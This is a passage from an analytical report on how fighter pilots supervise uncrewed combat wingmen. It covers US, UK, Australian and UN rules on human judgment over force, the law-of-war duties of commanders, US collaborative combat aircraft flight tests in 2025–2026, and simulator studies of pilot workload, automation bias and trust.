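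The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons works by consensus. Its 2023 report listed measures that states should take where necessary, including limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and giving operators appropriate training and instructions. Delegates have since worked on a longer draft, known as the rolling text, but they disagree about how to describe the human role. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and Australia was not among them.

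Britain's JSP 936, the defence ministry's rulebook for dependable AI, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". The policy behind it, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is more specific and requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. Where machine learning is too opaque to explain fully, the policy accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs that satisfies those formally accountable. A British commander might therefore rely on a well-documented record of what a wingman does, even if nobody can fully explain why.

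Australia has told the UN group that it uses a "system of control" that covers a weapon's whole life, from design to evaluation after use, and includes training and certification. This suits an aircraft that returns from its missions, because crews and engineers can use each sortie to correct the training. But like the American directive, it sets no minimum score for pilots.

### What a commander must be able to foresee

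Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the most detailed treaty rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Distinction limits attacks to military objectives, so before giving a wingman a lethal task, the commander needs to know what its software is likely to classify as an enemy aircraft. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, so the commander must also consider where a missile or a burning aircraft might come down. Precaution requires feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. The attacker must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

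None of these rules requires perfect foresight. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A pilot who sends out a wingman without reading a known warning about its target recognition would struggle to meet that test.

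How much the pilot must predict depends on the order. When the pilot approves a single shot, the prediction covers one target and the short time until the missile arrives. If the pilot lets a wingman attack anything it classes as hostile in a block of sky for the next 30 minutes, the prediction has to cover every aircraft that might enter, including an airliner diverting around a storm. The UN text's limits on area and duration therefore help commanders as well as lawyers.

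Behaviour that nobody can explain can sometimes satisfy these rules, because they depend on what the commander expects to happen, and a good test record can support an expectation without showing how the software reached its decisions. But if errors must be very rare, the record has to be very long. When testers find no errors in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 trials without a wrong identification, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an error. The law sets no such figure, and even 30,000 trials in clear skies would reveal little about what happens under jamming.

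Unexplained behaviour is a greater problem for the duty to call off an attack, because the pilot may have only a few seconds to tell whether the wingman is chasing a real threat or a decoy. Even when the wingman's behaviour is familiar, the pilot has to consider which civilians are nearby, as UNIDIR's separate category of predictable effects implies.

The table sets out the main duties in these texts and whether each comes with a threshold that a tester or trainer could measure.

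| Duty | Who bears it | Measurable threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow appropriate human judgment over force (Directive 3000.09) | The services that develop the weapon | No |
| Test against adaptive adversaries (Directive 3000.09) | The services, with oversight by Pentagon test officials | No, only "sufficient confidence" |
| Complete an engagement within the intended time and area, stop, or get operator input (Directive 3000.09) | The services, through the design | Partly: each mission has limits, but the text gives no permitted rate of breaches |
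| Make displays understandable to trained operators (Directive 3000.09) | The services | No |
| Certify that operators have had training (Directive 3000.09) | The services | Only whether the certificate exists |
| Train users to mitigate automation bias (Political Declaration) | Endorsing states | No |
| Limit targets, duration, area and scale where necessary (UN expert group) | States | No figures |
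| Verify targets, weigh civilian harm and call off unlawful attacks (law of war) | Those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack | No figures, only a reasonable person's judgment |

### Too vague, or flexible enough

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. In a wingman squadron, a pilot who studies each target for 20 seconds and one who approves every request within a second could therefore both be said to exercise human judgment.

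The US government defends the wording as deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a "flexible term", because no single level of judgment suits every situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, described the senior review as "incredibly rigorous". It also quoted Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, as saying the directive's basic approach was still sound.

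The defenders have a good case against putting one number in a directive that covers ships, missiles and aircraft. A 20-second check might be reasonable before a long-range shot but fatal when a missile is incoming. That is a reason to set the numbers elsewhere, such as in the qualification standard for pilots who command the FQ-42. The standard could specify how many false identifications a pilot must catch in a simulator and how soon after a software update the pilot must retake the test.

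These documents are good evidence of what governments intend, or at least of what they are willing to promise, but poor evidence of what squadrons do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon or forced a change in the training for one.

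Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concludes that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It cites a dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute does suggest that officials want to keep that option, but it concerned the terms of a software contract and provides no evidence of how the Air Force tests wingmen or prepares pilots to command them.

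Congress was still considering safeguards in late October 2026, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). A Senate committee had approved a defence bill with provisions on human judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the legislation did not detail what such judgment would look like. A House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require human oversight under federal law, with the stated aim of "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". A later administration would find a statute harder to drop than a directive, but the Air Force would still have to decide how well a pilot must perform, because the bill's wording does not specify it.

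## Flight tests with crewed fighters

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, but the flights that the Air Force and its contractors have made public are at an earlier stage. Most tested whether a pilot could send an order to an uncrewed aircraft and whether the aircraft would carry it out. The first flights used other drones as stand-ins for the FQ-42 and FQ-44.

### Stand-in drones, 2025 to early 2026

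In 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, small uncrewed jets, in an air combat training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base (Hodges, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). Hodges does not make clear whether four drones flew at once or the two crews took turns with the same pair. In the Eglin tests that Maj. McMullen described, the software flew the drones and requested permission before each simulated shot.

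Hodges, who writes for the Air Force Research Laboratory, says the flight reduced pilot workload and improved situational awareness, but gives no measurements. Whether the drones reduce workload depends on what they are compared with, since two that fly themselves are surely less work than two the pilot has to steer, but probably more work than none. The F-15E also carries a second crew member who could share the work, while the F-16C pilot is alone. Hodges does not report how the F-15E crew divided the work, or which displays and datalinks the two jets used.

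The F-22, which will command the first CCAs, also has only one seat. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reported that on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The orders went through the computing module and paired radios that TWZ described.

It is less clear what the MQ-20 did with the orders. General Atomics spoke of a "hypothetical mission", and Lockheed Martin (2025) wrote that the pilot commanded the drone to execute "a specific mission profile". That sounds like a task the team had prepared beforehand, much like a play. If so, the flight is good evidence that the drone received and obeyed the order, but weak evidence of how its software would handle an unplanned situation.

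General Atomics paid for the demonstration while it was competing with Anduril for the CCA production contract. It told Breaking Defense (2025) that it was uniquely positioned to start pairing drones with the F-22. Lockheed Martin then announced that its own engineers had "led and orchestrated" the flight. Both companies had a commercial reason to publicise a success, and neither published figures on the pilot's workload. TWZ adds that outsiders do not know how much similar testing has taken place in secret, so the Air Force may have much better evidence than the public.

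On 23 February 2026, General Atomics announced that an F-22 had again commanded an MQ-20 in a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) identifies the cockpit interface as Autonodyne's Bashi and describes the connection only as a tactical datalink. The pilot told the drone to manoeuvre, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol (guarding an assigned area against enemy aircraft) and carry out simulated attacks.

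These orders left very different amounts of work to the software. A patrol order lets it choose the route. A pilot who adjusts waypoints does some of the wingman's navigation, and in the studies that Cummings and colleagues compared, operators who navigated by hand managed only one or two aircraft. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, praised the "flawless execution" of the mission and said the autonomy used the drone's sensors to make independent decisions. The company did not disclose which decisions, or how often the pilot used waypoints instead of broader orders.

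### A crash and the first missile shot

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the purpose-built aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The autopilot had miscalculated the weight and centre of gravity. It was a new, high-performance design, Alexander explained in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). The Air Force paused the prototype's flights until 21 May.

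The MQ-20, by contrast, had served as a stand-in for more than five years, and its maker described its mission autonomy as mature. Its smooth flights with the F-22 were therefore weak evidence of how a new airframe with a new autopilot would behave. A pilot who had learned to trust an MQ-20 would have had to build that trust again with the YFQ-42A.

In July 2026, the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. It was the first shot by an American CCA. Before the shot, testers flew the aircraft with inert missiles attached to see how it handled, and then checked in a simulated environment that it executed an operator's commands precisely.

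*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) includes Anduril's account of the shot. The aircraft took off from Edwards, and the company's Lattice software received a target track (data on the target's position and movement). An operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired. Because the target was digital, the shot tested the path from order to launch but did not require the software to tell a real enemy from an airliner.

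The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes Gen. Dale White as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if a person authorises the attack and the software then performs the remaining steps. The Air Force did not explain how long an authorisation lasts or whether it can be cancelled just before launch, both of which a commander would need to know.

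It also did not say where the operator was. Anduril called the shot "beyond-line-of-sight", which is consistent with an operator at a distant ground station but does not prove there was one. Reports also conflict on whether the missile had an explosive warhead. An Air Force spokesperson described it as inert in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), but The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) notes that it appeared to carry the yellow band that marks an explosive warhead. The disagreement matters little for supervision, but it shows how limited the public record is.

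Other countries had already used physical targets. In December 2025, a Turkish Kızılelma launched two air-to-air missiles, one at a target drone, and later that month an Australian MQ-28 successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. A physical target is a harder test than a digital one because the missile has to find and follow a real object. The test is still much easier than combat, since everyone on the range knows which aircraft is the target.

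### Fighters and CCAs in the air together

During the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both American prototypes for the first time. D'Urso reports that the fighters did not control the drones on those flights, although photographs of an F-35 in formation with a YFQ-44 could suggest that they did. Pilots could see how the drones moved, but could not learn how they responded to orders.

In early October, an F-22 pilot issued the first such orders, described as "high-level tactical directives", to a single YFQ-44A. The YFQ-44A's autonomy software turned them into what the Air Force called dynamic flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Anduril had already tried the control system in simulations, with the real software and hardware, and on the aircraft itself. The F-22 pilot had far more help than a squadron pilot commanding wingmen in wartime would have. Two test units, a software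 engineering group and the F-22 programme office were among those that took part, according to *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, a Taiwanese news report by 曾 (2026).

In its description, the Air Force did not say how many orders the pilot gave or whether the pilot had to repeat any. It has also been unclear which datalink CCAs will use. TWZ thought the most likely candidate was the link that F-22s already use among themselves, which is hard to intercept and jam. An enemy who could not find or jam the link would have fewer ways to cut pilots off from their wingmen, so the choice of link matters as much to supervision as the cockpit display does.

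The first report of CCAs flying in formation with one another came in November. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) writes that Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy, flew the aircraft in a "multi-ship" formation and carried out air combat tactics beyond visual range. If wingmen can keep their own places, the commander has one less thing to manage. Coordination also creates the risk of hidden interactions that Spazian and colleagues described. One successful formation flight is a start on testing for these interactions, but rare ones may take hundreds of flights to appear.

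The YFQ-42A fired its first missile the same month, launching an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The target was again digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Firing from the internal bay was a new test of the aircraft, but because the target was digital, the identification problem was unchanged since July.

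The table compares the American flights on four features that a combat mission would combine.

| Flight | CCA prototype? | Fighter pilot in command? | Wingmen per commander | Missile fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eglin, 2025 | No (XQ-58A) | Yes | Two | No, simulated shots |
| Nevada, October 2025 | No (MQ-20) | Yes | One | No |
| Edwards, February 2026 | No (MQ-20) | Yes | One | No, simulated attacks |
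| Mojave, July 2026 | Yes (YFQ-44A) | Not stated | One | Yes, at a digital target |
| F-22 control flight, October 2026 | Yes (YFQ-44A) | Yes | One | No, simulated tasks |
| Formation flight, reported November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, but several aircraft flew | None reported |
| China Lake, November 2026 | Yes (YFQ-42A) | Unclear | One | Yes, at a digital target |

No flight in the table is known to have put a fighter pilot in charge of several CCAs that fired missiles. Testing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to trace, but some problems appear only when these elements are combined. For example, a pilot might miss one wingman's fuel warning while approving a shot by another.

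### Valiant Shield and Emerald Flag

Trevithick and Altman reproduce a photograph from Valiant Shield 2026, a large exercise, that shows an American F-15EX flying beside an MQ-28 Ghost Bat. The photograph cannot show who was commanding the Ghost Bat, and they give no results from the exercise, so their account adds little to what is known about command.

The American CCAs' first large exercise is Emerald Flag. The test wing at Eglin has led the exercise since 2020, and it focuses on networks and command systems. On 3 December 2026, an Air Force spokesperson confirmed that CCAs had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to take part. Flight trackers followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, about 1,785 miles away. The Air Force had published no results by 5 December.

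In September, Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, which is preparing the aircraft for service, said the exercise would be small. It would be the first live demonstration of the CCA's whole chain of actions, and the first time the aircraft joined older and newer fighters in an attack meant to win control of the air. He wanted to learn whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked, but he also expected "intangibles like trust in the CCA".

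Trust will be the harder of these to assess. An engineer can check a pilot's report that the radio worked, but a pilot's report of trusting the CCA more could reflect either sound learning or the start of complacency. Testers could help distinguish the two by recording what each pilot expected a wingman to do and comparing it with what the wingman did. Four aircraft in one exercise would still provide few examples of failure unless the testers introduced some on purpose.

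### What officials say is unsolved

Lt. Gen. Cropsey gave his warning about pilots and data at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation, two days before the Air Force confirmed that the aircraft had left for Emerald Flag. He said a "massive cognitive load" was already "literally overwhelming" the ability of operators in general to do everything asked of them in real time. Trevithick quotes him as warning that, with CCAs, the Air Force risks drowning people in data "once we get it all connected" if it is not careful.

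Cropsey's warning is about the step after these demonstrations, when many aircraft and sensors send data to one person who has to decide what to attack. An F-22 pilot directing one drone in a prepared scenario does not yet face the flood of data that Cropsey fears, so a successful demonstration does not show that the warning is wrong.

Cropsey's model for a solution is the mobile phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works well for steering and formation orders, because the pilot rarely needs to know how the software carries them out, but it works less well for weapons. A display that reduced a radar contact to the word "hostile" would make the decision easy but hide the evidence the pilot needs to catch a commission error. A better display might keep the choice simple while marking when the wingman's sensors and the fighter's own sensors disagree.

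Pilots also have to avoid hitting their wingmen, which the Marine Corps called a continuing challenge in an earlier TWZ report that Trevithick cites. To do this, they need to be able to predict a wingman's movements over very short periods. A commander may be content to learn within half a minute which part of the sky a distant wingman will search, but an unexpected turn by a nearby one can leave only seconds to react. The pilot can keep more distance, which makes close formations less useful, or watch the wingman more closely, which leaves less attention for the other aircraft.

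The April crash shows why pilots might worry. The autopilot also has to execute any turn away from a crewed aircraft, so good tactics from the mission autonomy would offer little protection if the autopilot could not carry them out. Successful formation flights are encouraging, but a few flights cannot rule out a rare fault, and even that would be unacceptable because collisions are so serious.

The Navy believes fighter pilots need to gain trust in uncrewed wingmen by actually flying with them, according to another TWZ report that Trevithick links to. This view is in some tension with the US Air Force's plan to do much of its CCA training virtually. Cropsey defends virtual work because it lets people make errors before "flesh and blood" are at risk.

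A simulator contains only the behaviour its designers put into it, so a pilot who has trained there may meet an unfamiliar delay or turn on the first real flight. Real flights expose pilots to that behaviour, but they are poorly suited to teaching rare or dangerous failures, because testers cannot safely let a wingman turn towards a crewed fighter to see whether the pilot notices. Live flights may be best used to check the simulator's accuracy, with pilots encountering most failures on the ground. DARPA has also measured pilots' trust during real flights, which could help show how closely simulated and real flights agree.

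### How far a few successes go

There is fairly strong evidence that a pilot in a single-seat fighter can send a drone a task and have it carried out. Pilots in three types of fighter have directed three types of uncrewed aircraft, and F-22 pilots have done so with more than one drone and more than one set of control equipment. Software from one company has also flown on another company's aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports semi-autonomous flights with Collins software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44.

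The evidence for reliability is much weaker. In the public record, fighter pilots commanded uncrewed aircraft in four American demonstrations: at Eglin, over Nevada, from Edwards and in the October 2026 flight with the YFQ-44A. Even if all four went perfectly, a system that fails on half of its flights would have a one in sixteen chance of the same result, so four successes cannot rule out a very high failure rate. The aircraft and software also changed between demonstrations, so they did not test the same system four times.

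The record is weaker still because companies can choose which results to announce. A company that succeeds in one of three attempts at a demonstration can report only the success. There is no evidence that this happened here, but readers cannot check because the announcements do not give the number of attempts. Crashes are harder to hide than a missed order or a wrong turn that the pilot quickly corrected. Commanders need to know about these smaller errors because they show where the aircraft needs watching.

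The flights are also a poor guide to workload with the three to eight wingmen that officials and companies have suggested. With one wingman, a pilot never has to leave one aircraft waiting while helping another, so the queueing delays in Cummings and Mitchell's formula cannot occur. The delay from failing to notice a problem can still occur, and it was larger than the queueing delay in their experiment. Testers could measure it with one wingman by timing how long the pilot takes to spot a fault while flying the fighter and dealing with an opponent.

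The Air Force has some good reasons for not publishing such figures, since an enemy could use them to choose when and how to attack. It could still publish less sensitive ones after Emerald Flag, such as how many orders the pilots gave, how many they had to repeat, and how often a wingman surprised them. The number of orders is needed to interpret the number of surprises, because five surprises in 1,000 orders would suggest that pilots could predict their wingmen well in that scenario, while five in 20 would suggest that they could not.

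## Simulator and instrumented-flight experiments with pilots

Researchers in Germany and France have used simulators to measure workload and errors. The American flight tests have produced no public figures on either. In a simulator, researchers can repeat a mission, introduce faults and time every order. American and Canadian teams have tried to measure trust during flights in real aircraft. The experiments are small, partly because few fighter pilots are available, and none used the software or displays of the FQ-42 or FQ-44.

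### Measuring workload, awareness and trust

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate, among other things, the mental effort and time pressure of a task they have just finished. Researchers can also give pilots a second task, such as answering radio calls, and count the calls they miss, since a pilot who misses more has less attention to spare.

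In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) measured the awareness of pilots controlling increasing numbers of uncrewed aircraft. They asked the pilots during the mission where their aircraft were and timed how long each pilot's gaze took to respond. A slow response suggests that the pilot has lost track of an aircraft, although a pilot busy with something more urgent may also look late.

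Trust is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it from what pilots say, what they do and how their bodies react. Chen and colleagues cite a review of bodily measures, including heart-rate variability and brain activity.

| Measure | What it records | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The pilot's own rating of trust | A recent error, or a general opinion of the makers |
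| Gaze and checking | How often the pilot looks at what the automation is doing | A display that is hard to read, or a lack of time to look |
| Takeovers | When the pilot switches the automation off | Impatience, or a wish to practise |
| Acceptance of advice | How often the pilot follows right and wrong advice | Too little time to check it |
| Bodily signals | Changes in heart rate or brain activity | Effort, fear or the forces of a tight turn |

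These measures can disagree even when each is accurate. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, point out that people may rely on automation more when their workload overwhelms them. An F-22 pilot with a missile approaching might accept every target a wingman proposes and afterwards give the wingman a low trust rating. Hobbs and Li also write that people generally first assume automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly once it makes a mistake.

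Researchers also need to know the automation's error rate to judge whether trust is calibrated, and they can be most certain of that rate if they introduce the errors deliberately.

### Commanding three aircraft in the Munich simulator

*Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025, Bundeswehr University Munich) reports a test of task-based guidance with 18 German Air Force fighter pilots. The pilots sat in a simulated fighter cockpit and gave uncrewed aircraft tasks such as photographing a site or attacking a radar. Software then chose the manoeuvres using rules written by engineers, so the results may not apply to aircraft that have learned their tactics.

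| Study | Pilots (mean fighter hours) | Uncrewed aircraft | What varied | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of commands | 10 (785) | 3 | Nothing; all flew one mission | Correct and incorrect uses, judged in a replay |
| Ratings of the system | 6 (1,281) | 3 | Nothing; all flew one mission | Questionnaires, including one on trust |
| Ways of giving orders | 8 (1,196), including the previous 6 | 3 | Touch gestures, voice, gaze with buttons, or free choice; a second task | Vehicles stopped, wrong targets, workload |
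| Decision aid with planted errors | The same 8 | Software chose which one attacked | Type of aid; whether it was right | Targets attacked, wrong orders, time, workload, trust |

In the first study, the pilots hunted two missile launchers and then supported troops on the ground. Dudek replayed the mission with each pilot and asked why they had used or not used a command. The replays showed 178 correct uses, 39 faulty ones, 22 cases in which a pilot overlooked or avoided a suitable command, and 2 in which a pilot used one for an unintended purpose. Dudek counted a run of similar commands as one use, so these figures do not give an error rate.

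In 16 of the 39 faulty uses, the pilot accepted a default altitude that put the aircraft above the clouds, where it could not take usable photographs. In nine others, the software assigned a task to a different aircraft than the pilot intended, including five times to the pilot's own fighter. The software worked as written in these cases, but the pilots had not predicted what it would do.

Positioning aircraft accounted for 56 of the 178 correct uses. Pilots sometimes placed an aircraft near the next likely target in advance, and sometimes corrected poor positioning by the software. Each correction takes time from the other aircraft and so lowers fan-out.

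In the second study, trust ratings ranged from middling to fairly positive. The pilots found it somewhat harder to predict what an aircraft would do than to understand what it had done. One pilot objected that an aircraft had flown within range of an air-defence site to attack an enemy aircraft. Dudek suggests displaying an aircraft's next steps as well as its current action, which is similar to the Eglin testers' recommendation to show intent.

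The third study compared ways of giving orders. Enemy vehicles tried to cross a river, and the pilots had to send aircraft to destroy them while sparing one type of vehicle. Each pilot flew 12 short missions. The pilots stopped 85.5% of the vehicles with touch gestures, 84.8% with voice commands and 81.7% with gaze and buttons. The median order took about nine seconds by touch or voice, excluding the time a pilot takes to notice that an aircraft needs one.

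The measures in this study contradict one another. The pilots rated voice as the fastest and least demanding method, and when they could choose, they used it for 76% of orders and touch for 2%. Yet orders by touch were marginally faster, and NASA-TLX workload scores were lower for touch (50.8) than for voice (53.8). The workload scores did not correlate with the share of vehicles stopped.

The pilots may still have had good reasons for preferring voice. Touch worked badly when symbols crowded together on the map, and the pilots said that reliability mattered most to them. Excluding each pilot's first mission, they attacked no forbidden vehicles using voice, five using touch and five using gaze, out of 132 opportunities per method. But they missed more radio calls when giving commands by voice. The simulator did not reproduce the radio traffic of a real mission, so voice commands probably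 worked better in it than they would in flight.

### A decision aid that sometimes errs

Dudek's fourth study dealt with commission errors. Pilots might avoid them if they decided first and the software flagged problems afterwards, because they would have their own answer to compare with the software's. Dudek expected this arrangement, which the thesis calls a critique system, to be slower than having the software propose an answer first, but to help pilots catch the software's mistakes.

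Each of the eight pilots flew two missions containing 24 groups of objects. A new group appeared on the map every 20 seconds. It consisted of an enemy target surrounded by other objects, usually including some neutral ones. The pilot chose a direction of attack, in 15-degree steps, and one of two fuse settings, which gave 48 possible combinations. The blast had to destroy every enemy object and no neutral one. In the hardest groups only one or two combinations worked, and four groups in each mission had no solution. An overlay on the map showed the expected damage from the chosen settings.

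In one mission, the aid filled in the settings and the pilot could change them. In the other, the pilot chose first, and the aid flagged the choice if it calculated a better answer. For 4 of the 24 groups in each mission, Dudek made the aid err, usually by having it recommend an attack that would hit a neutral object. The pilots knew that both aids could err and that they themselves were responsible for the result, but they had encountered no errors in their 25-minute training mission.

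The results below leave out the groups that had no solution.

| Result | Aid proposes first | Aid criticises the pilot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 93.8% | 89.4% |
| Median time to set up an attack | 6.3 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Wrong orders when the aid was right (136 cases) | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong orders when the aid was wrong (24 cases) | 1 | 3 |

The critique system was slower, as Dudek had expected. With a new group every 20 seconds, it took up about half of the pilot's time, compared with less than a third for the proposals. It also did not reduce errors. Three wrong orders followed a faulty critique, and each time the pilot had adopted the software's answer without checking it.

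In one of those cases, the pilot had deliberately entered bad settings to make the aid reveal its own answer. Replays showed that pilots did this eight times in all. This turned the critique system back into a slower proposal system, and the pilots lost the benefit of thinking first.

The error counts are too small to settle which aid is safer. If both were equally likely to lead to a wrong order, four errors would still split three to one or more unevenly about 60% of the time. Pilots found the critique system's mistakes more obvious, which counts in its favour. They also trusted it less, although Dudek had planted the same number of errors in both aids. A faulty critique contradicted pilots even when they were right, which may have made its failures more memorable but no easier to correct.

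Dudek concludes that proposals suit frequent, minor decisions and that critiques may suit rare, important ones. The advice on proposals has better support than the advice on critiques, which rests on the ratings. Planners could also give more or less help depending on the situation. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System*, Heilemann and Schulte tested three levels of help with German Air Force pilots. The software gave a hint, simplified the planning task or took it over.

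Only one of the 24 faulty proposals ended in a wrong order, which is encouraging, although pilots may have run out of time on some of the others. But the overlay showed them what a bad setting would hit, and two of the wrong orders came after a pilot had zoomed in too far to see all of it. Dudek notes that software often cannot predict consequences this reliably. A pilot deciding whether a distant radar contact is an airliner has no such overlay, and would probably catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

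### Judging a drone's targets while flying

The Munich pilots could leave their own jet circling by itself while they set up attacks. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), participants had to keep flying while they did a second task. Forty French military aircrew, with an average age of about 24, steered a virtual-reality fighter along a low-level route for 15 minutes. Ten times per flight, a display showed a target proposed by a drone and a statement of the target's position relative to another object. Participants had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct. They did not command the drones.

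Half of the statements were false, so a person who guessed would have been wrong about 50% of the time. On the first flight, the two groups were wrong 48% and 51% of the time. Requiring human approval adds almost no protection at that level of accuracy.

Eighteen of the participants then spent 45 minutes practising the task on a desktop computer, and the other 22 did not. On a second flight a day later, the error rate was 25% in the trained group and 43% in the untrained group. The trained group's average response time fell from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds, and the untrained group's from 7.9 to 7.1.

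Workload ratings fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 14.0 to 12.5 with training and from 14.4 to 13.2 without it. Hurault and colleagues suggest that the participants were rating the whole mission, including the flying, not just the target task. A squadron that evaluated the training by questionnaire alone would have concluded that it made no difference.

The experiment tests skill better than it tests reliance, because all participants have a reason to examine each proposal when half are false. With a more reliable wingman, complacency could reduce the benefit of the practice.

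### Coordination when the task changes

Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment have studied how a pilot and a wingman should divide and adjust their work. In *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments*, Stensrud and colleagues use the example of a fighter with a loyal wingman to distinguish coordination through a plan, such as a prescribed route, from coordination through feedback, in which each side adjusts to what the other is doing. They argue that the two methods can complement each other. *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* builds on the group's earlier argument that the right mix depends on how fast tasks change, and adds that it also depends on how complex the surroundings are.

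The cloud problem in Munich shows why a plan may need feedback. With a preset altitude, the pilot has one less decision to make in clear weather. But if cloud blocks the camera, the aircraft has to report it, or the pilot has to notice that no usable photographs are arriving.

The Norwegian group illustrates its ideas with a worked scenario and recommends experiments and simulation as the next step. Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) proposed one such experiment in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied a safety-engineering method to coordination in a drone-swarm simulator in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*. This work can help researchers decide what to test, but it does not yet show how well pilots perform.

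### Trust measured in real aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used dogfighting to study whether pilots would let software fly while they managed a wider battle. In DARPA's 2021 description, a pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer and worked on a battle-management task. A safety pilot in front made the control movements that an AI called for, which gave the back-seat pilot the impression that the software was flying. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's bodily responses and head and eye direction. A pilot who kept looking up from the battle task to check the manoeuvring presumably trusted the software less.

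With this arrangement, researchers measured the pilot's checking under real acceleration, which a fixed simulator cannot provide. The acceleration also makes the data harder to interpret, because a tight turn raises a pilot's heart rate even if the pilot trusts the software completely. The pilot was also riding in the aircraft that the software appeared to control, whereas a wingman's commander sits in a different aircraft, faces less personal danger from the wingman's mistakes and has a poorer view of them.

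The Operator Performance Laboratory (OPL) at the University of Iowa, which flew the L-29, later took part in a test that more closely resembled the commander's job. A "battle manager" in a cockpit used a touchscreen to command AI-controlled aircraft (OPL, 2024).

The programme's best-known flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. In 2023, it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights. The flights moved the software from simulation into a real fighter manoeuvring close to another.

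The safety pilots did not take over on those flights, which is good evidence that the software stayed within its safety limits. It is weaker evidence of trust, because the pilots' main job was to watch the software, while a commander has to run a battle. The software also kept changing, and DARPA counted more than 100,000 altered lines of code over 21 flights.

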